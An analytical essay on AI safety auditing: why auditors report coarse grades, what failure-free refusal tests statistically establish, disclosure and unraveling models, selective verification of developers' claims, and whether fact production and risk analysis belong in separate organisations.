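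Evidence from energy labels suggests that readers don't always do better with coarse grades. In 2005, the US Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the exact figures on EnergyGuide labels with stars. After reviewing the research and running its own tests, the commission concluded that consumers learned most from exact information about expected energy costs, according to Harbaugh and Rasmusen. A yearly cost in dollars is easier to understand than a safety score, so the result may not apply to AI. But an auditor that says it uses broad grades for its readers' sake should test whether they do worse with finer ones. It could also publish a simple grade with the full results in an annex.

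### How to tell the causes apart

Changes in who pays, and differences in who gets the detail, offer clues to why a report is coarse.

| Reason for the coarse report | If someone other than the developer pays | What a regulator should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Bias caused by the developer's payment | More detail | The same broad bands as the public |
| The certifier's own profit | More detail, if the new payer wants it | Only what the certifier finds profitable to reveal |
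| Attracting voluntary participants | No change unless audits become compulsory | Little extra, if developers fear the regulator |
| Keeping clients from aiming at the line | No change | Full results |
| Attackers or trade secrets | No change | Full results |
| Readers who can't use fine grades | No change | Full results |

The comparison between payers works best when only the payer changes, as with S&P and Moody's. If a regulator made audits compulsory and took over payment in the same year, more detailed reports could mean either that auditors had become less biased or that they no longer needed to attract developers. Developers can't opt out under the Illinois law, so if the published summaries are as vague as voluntary reports, the need to attract developers can't be the reason.

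It also helps to know whether the auditor fixed its scale before the audit. An auditor that switches from five grades to pass or fail after seeing a client's results probably isn't following a plan to inform the public, unless it has found a flaw that attackers could use. A scale fixed in advance is better, but it doesn't rule out bias. Lizzeri's certifier fixes its rule in advance to make money, and readers can't check whether a biased auditor has graded a system correctly.

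How an auditor uses its scale may be more informative than the number of grades on it, because a biased auditor can print more grades than it can credibly distinguish. If systems with the top grade later cause trouble as often as those several grades below, the extra grades carried no information. Upward bias blurs distinctions most among the safest systems, whereas a certifier trying to attract middling developers has no reason to hide the best scores. A report that gives exact results for the strongest systems and only a pass to the rest therefore looks more like a deliberate choice than the effect of bias.

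If an auditor withholds a detail to keep it from attackers, it should be able to publish that detail once the developer has fixed the flaw. Agreeing on a fixed release date before the audit would let readers check whether security was the real reason.

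## How rating a developer differs from verifying a concrete claim

A rating such as "This developer is low risk" depends on how the auditor weighs many pieces of evidence, often private ones, and readers can't repeat that weighing. They can check a concrete claim, such as "This model gave a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of the prompts in this test set," once the auditor releases the details of the test. Anyone who has the prompts, the model and the scoring rule can run the test again.

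Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the company behind it. An auditor that runs a test to find a model's failure rate is evaluating the model. If the developer has already announced a rate and the auditor checks it, the auditor is verifying a claim.

The idea of holding AI developers to checkable claims predates most of today's audits. By 2020, technology companies had published many nonbinding ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and argument. The evidence only had to make a claim more or less likely to be true. Their ten recommendations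 included research into how to pay for outside audits, logs for safety-critical systems, and a detailed count of the computing power used in a single project. They conceded that some important claims can't be verified, and that verification alone would not make developers behave responsibly.

### What 300 clean trials establish

An auditor has a list of 100,000 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. It draws 300 at random, and the model refuses to help with any of them. If the model would fail on a share p of the whole list, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

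p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on the list is below about 1%. This means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the auditor believed before the test.

With no failures, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An auditor needs about 3,000 failure-free trials to lower it to 0.1%, and about 3 million to lower it to one in a million. A single failure in the original 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

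The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor tries 30 rewordings of each of only ten requests, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, the auditor has in effect run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Even a properly run test leaves much room for failure. A model that fails on 0.1% of the list would pass 74% of the time, so the test can barely distinguish it from a perfect one. With a million similar requests a day, that model would give 1,000 harmful answers. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random. They need only one that works, and a failure rate just under 1% would leave almost 1,000 of them on the list.

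The result covers one version of the model, one list of prompts and one scoring rule. It does not show whether a thief could copy the model's weights, how the model behaves when it works unsupervised for hours, or whether the developer would act on a warning from its own staff. All three affect whether the developer is "low risk".

### Why silence counts as bad news

A cheap-talk report uses broad bands because the auditor can exaggerate without penalty. If readers can check a result, exaggeration fails, and the auditor can choose only whether to publish. Grossman and Milgrom separately analysed this situation in 1981, using models in which the sender can prove any true statement. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) contrasts those models with its own.

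In a simple model, every developer knows its safety level θ, all levels between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and publishing proof is free. If nobody published, readers would estimate every developer at 0.5, so those above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The remaining developers would then average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. That would lower the average to 0.125, and the process would repeat until only a developer with θ = 0 had no reason to publish. Readers could therefore infer that a developer that published nothing had a safety level of 0.

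Economists call this unraveling. It happens because each developer wants readers to think it is safer than they otherwise would, which is also why exact cheap-talk scores are uninformative.

Publishing usually costs something, however. The test takes money and staff time, and the results may help competitors or plaintiffs. If publishing costs c, a developer at the threshold τ gets τ − c by publishing and τ/2 by staying silent, since the silent developers are spread evenly between 0 and τ. These are equal when

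τ = 2c

Developers below 2c therefore stay silent. With c = 0.1, readers learn the exact level of every developer above 0.2 and estimate the others at 0.1. The remaining variance is about 0.0007, compared with 0.016 for a three-band report from an auditor with perfect evidence and a bias of 0.05. Readers would learn less from verifiable reports than from those three bands only if the cost exceeded 0.29, and at a cost of 0.5 or more no developer publishes.

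The two kinds of report also differ in which developers they leave hard to tell apart. A cheap-talk report with an upward bias puts the safest systems in the widest band, while costly disclosure makes only the least safe systems hard to distinguish. A hospital that wants to avoid any system below 0.2 can refuse to buy from developers that disclose nothing.

Developers may also be silent because they have nothing to publish. Suppose again that publishing is free, but that a quarter of developers have never run the test and readers can't tell which ones. A developer that has run it then stays silent if its result is below one-third. The silent group consists of the untested quarter, who average 1/2, and another quarter with poor results, who average 1/6, so readers estimate the group at 1/3. If every developer had to run the test, those with poor results could no longer pass as untested, even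 if publication stayed voluntary, because readers would know that a silent developer was holding back a result.

Organisations that rate AI companies have to decide how to score information that a developer doesn't disclose. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, described the dilemma in a 2026 forum post. If a rater makes its best guess about the missing information, a developer that is doing worse than the rater would guess gains by withholding it. If the rater gives low scores for missing information, the scores no longer show what it believes, and the developer can tell its staff that the rater has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

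In the unraveling model, this dilemma is milder than it looks, because the right estimate for a silent developer is already pessimistic. How pessimistic depends on why developers might be silent. The right estimate is 0.1 if publishing costs 0.1, 0.4 if it costs 0.4, and one-third in the example with untested developers. A rater that assumes the worst is too harsh in all three cases, and one that assumes the average of 0.5 is too generous. Raters could make their scores more credible by publishing one score based on what the developer has shown and another based on what the rater infers from its silence.

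### When the test result is noisy

The threshold of 2c assumes that readers learn the exact truth from what a developer publishes. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a firm knows its own value and decides whether to pay for disclosure, but the public sees the value only with random error. This error can lead every firm to disclose despite the cost, even though it garbles the firm's message.

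This is easiest to see from the position of the worst developer, with θ = 0. If the test is perfect, publishing gains it nothing, so it won't pay for the test. Now let the result have a reliability q of 0.9, in the sense used throughout these examples. Nine times out of ten, the result is 0, and readers, who know that the test sometimes errs, estimate 0.05. One time in ten, the result is random, and their estimate averages 0.5. The worst developer can therefore expect an estimate of

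0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

If readers take silence to mean 0, the least safe developer will pay up to 0.095 to publish. Safer developers expect to gain more, so they publish too. At a cost of 0.05, developers below 0.1 would stay silent if the test were perfect, but with this noisy test they all publish. More generally, every developer can be willing to publish if the cost is below (1 − q²)/2.

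Every developer publishes, but readers learn less than they would with the perfect test, even though a few developers would then stay silent. The readers' remaining variance is 0.016, compared with less than 0.0001 under the perfect test. Noisy disclosure still leaves readers better informed than cheap talk based on equally reliable evidence, which leaves a variance of 0.030 if the auditor's bias is 0.05.

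Bertomeu and colleagues mainly use bell-shaped distributions for both the firm's value and the error. They find that all firms disclose even when the cost and the typical error are each as large as the typical spread in firms' values. Above a critical cost, the model has two equilibria. In one, few firms disclose, and a higher cost reduces their number, as expected. In the other, most firms disclose, and a higher cost increases their number. A firm at the threshold accepts a higher cost only if silence becomes more damaging, which happens when only the very worst firms are silent. On a scale with a lowest and a highest value, a higher cost can increase disclosure only over a limited range of costs, if at all.

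Sellers may even prefer a useless test. In one version of the model, each firm secretly chooses how noisy its certificate will be, and they all choose the maximum. About 86% of firms then pay a high fee for a certificate from which investors learn only that the firm bought it. Lizzeri's certifier sold a similarly uninformative certificate, but in that model the certifier chose how much to reveal. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that their model could explain why so many companies buy expensive environmental and social ratings that critics consider unreliable.

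If most AI developers one day publish audit results, this alone won't show that the audits are informative. Readers would also need to know how often two auditors running the same test get the same answer. The model assumes that the firm knows its own value before it decides whether to disclose, but an AI developer may not. A developer that doesn't know how its system will perform reveals nothing by declining a test in advance, though it does reveal something if it sees the result and then withholds it.

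### When readers can check only one part

Most audit reports contain some claims that readers could check and some that they couldn't, and few readers have time to check even the checkable ones. Ball and Gao model a buyer who can inspect only one feature of a product before deciding whether to buy. The seller knows which features are good and always wants the sale. Like an auditor that always wants the top rating, the seller can't persuade anyone by words alone, but it can influence the decision by suggesting which feature to inspect.

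In an AI version of their numerical example, a system has four safeguards, and the number that work is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A hospital can test one of them. It will buy the system if it expects at least 1.5 to work. If it picks a safeguard at random and that safeguard works, it expects three to work in total and buys. If the safeguard fails, it expects only one to work and doesn't buy. Overall, it buys half the time.

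The developer would rather name its best safeguard. The hospital knows why the developer chose that one, but still benefits from testing it, because if the best safeguard fails, none of them work. If it passes, the hospital expects 2.5 safeguards to work, which is enough for it to buy. This happens 80% of the time.

A more demanding hospital, which buys only if it expects at least 2.2 working safeguards, would test one of the other three instead. The best safeguard passes even if it is the only one that works, so a hospital relying on it would buy too many weak systems. The developer can still steer the hospital by naming its best three safeguards without ranking them. The hospital then tests one of those three at random and buys if it passes. The table shows how often the hospital buys in each case.

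| Safeguards that work | Hospital picks one at random | Developer names its best | Developer names its best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 60% |

If the hospital needs to expect more than about 2.3 working safeguards, the developer can no longer gain by steering the test.

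Listening to the advice makes a hospital worse off if it treats the named safeguard as typical, because it will expect three safeguards to work when it should expect 2.5. This doesn't happen to a hospital that understands the game, since it could always ignore the advice and choose which safeguard to test at random.

Ball and Gao also show that a single check can't sharply separate safe systems from slightly less safe ones, whatever the developer says. If the hospital always buys systems with four working safeguards, it must buy those with three at least 75% of the time, those with two at least 50% and those with one at least 25%. A developer with one broken safeguard can send the same message as a developer whose safeguards all work, and a single check will often miss the broken one. The result assumes that the hospital doesn't commit in advance to a rule for what to check, and that all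 safeguards matter equally. In practice, one broken safeguard against biological misuse might outweigh three working ones elsewhere.

### What a set of true claims can miss

A developer that chooses which claims an auditor verifies can steer readers in a similar way. Suppose a developer's scores in ten areas of safety are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it asks the auditor to verify only its three best scores, they will average 0.82. All three claims are true, but the other seven scores average 0.36. Readers who know that there are ten areas can work this out, because none of the missing scores can be higher than the lowest published one. Readers who don't know what the developer could have published can't tell what is missing, so they don't mark it down for leaving out the other seven areas.

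The same problem can arise within a single test. A model that fails on 1% of a list has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials. If the developer can repeat the test ten times with fresh samples and publish any clean result, it has about a 40% chance of getting one. To prevent this, the auditor could register the test in advance and report every attempt. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria, not just confirm results on those the company picked.

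A claim can also be true and important but still too narrow for the conclusion readers draw from it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one component and treats the result as an assessment of the whole. A test of a model's refusals doesn't cover the software around the model or the people who can switch off its safeguards. A model can also cause harm inside the company that built it without reaching a customer.

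Even within the area it covers, the test set may differ from real use. If the test prompts represent 90% of the requests a model receives, and nobody has tested the rest, a failure rate of up to 1% on the test could mean a rate of up to 10.9% overall. The developer may also have trained the model on the test questions, or the questions may not measure the danger they are meant to represent. Brundage and colleagues note that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met.

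Someone must still combine the claims into a decision. If ten upper bounds each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. That can be calculated, but the rest of the decision takes judgement. A regulator comparing a model that better resists cyber misuse with one that better resists biological misuse has to decide how much each danger matters and how likely the untested dangers are. If the auditor makes these judgements and reports only "low risk", the result is again a rating, even if every claim behind it was verified.

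### Auditing against standards

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover such gaps by assessing a company against standards as well as verifying its claims. The standards would be the company's own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Financial auditors similarly check the figures in a company's accounts and examine the internal controls that produced them.

When someone other than the developer writes the standard, the developer has a harder time avoiding awkward subjects. If the standard requires a test for biological misuse, readers know that a result should exist, and its absence counts against the developer. In the example with ten areas, readers learn from the standard about the seven that the developer would have left out.

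Standards also have gaps, though. Brundage and colleagues compared the risks covered by company policies, by the California and New York laws on frontier AI, and by the EU's code of practice. All of them fully cover information security. The company policies and the EU code only partly cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and the two state laws don't cover them at all. A developer could comply fully with either state law without any auditor checking for those harms. If the standard is the developer's own safety framework, as the Illinois law may allow, the developer also decides how demanding it is.

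Compliance with a standard can also be hard to check. An outsider can confirm that a developer ran a required test before release, but whether its safeguards were "adequate" is a matter of judgement, so an auditor that wants to please the developer can give a more favourable answer. Limiting standards to requirements that outsiders can check would avoid this problem, but it risks the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

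### Who should produce the facts and who should weigh them

Buck argues that Brundage and colleagues combine producing facts, for example by measuring a model's dangerous capabilities or trying to break into the company's computers, with analysing evidence to judge how much risk it implies. He thinks these two activities may belong in different organisations. They probably require different skills, so he doubts there is much benefit in one organisation doing both. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts when the risks are greatest, with companies reporting the rest.

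He classes the tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and the UK institute as producing facts, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as analysing evidence, and METR's report on the four companies as doing both.

Buck also asks whether a conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state. When a report gives a plain fact, such as the number of failures in a test, readers only have to trust that its authors aren't lying about it. When it concludes from private evidence that "things look ok", readers also have to trust the authors' judgement. Buck provisionally calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism. It lets an auditor use information that the company would never publish, but readers can't check the conclusion.

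The incentives discussed earlier are another reason to separate the two jobs. Whoever produces the facts usually needs the developer's permission to see the system, and so has a reason to please the developer, but others can check many of the results. The analyst's judgements are hard to check, but if the facts are public, the analyst doesn't need the developer's permission. Buck says that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them.

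The main objection to separating rating from testing is that an analyst who can't order new tests has to rely on the facts the developer and its testers chose to produce. An auditor doing both jobs can follow up a suspicious result, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit as problems emerge. Separation also does less good if most of the evidence stays confidential, because the analyst then needs the developer's permission to see it. A workable compromise would let the analyst require further tests without running them, and oblige the testers to publish every result that wouldn't help attackers. A second analyst could then rate the developer from the same facts, and any difference between the two ratings would show readers how much they depended on judgement.
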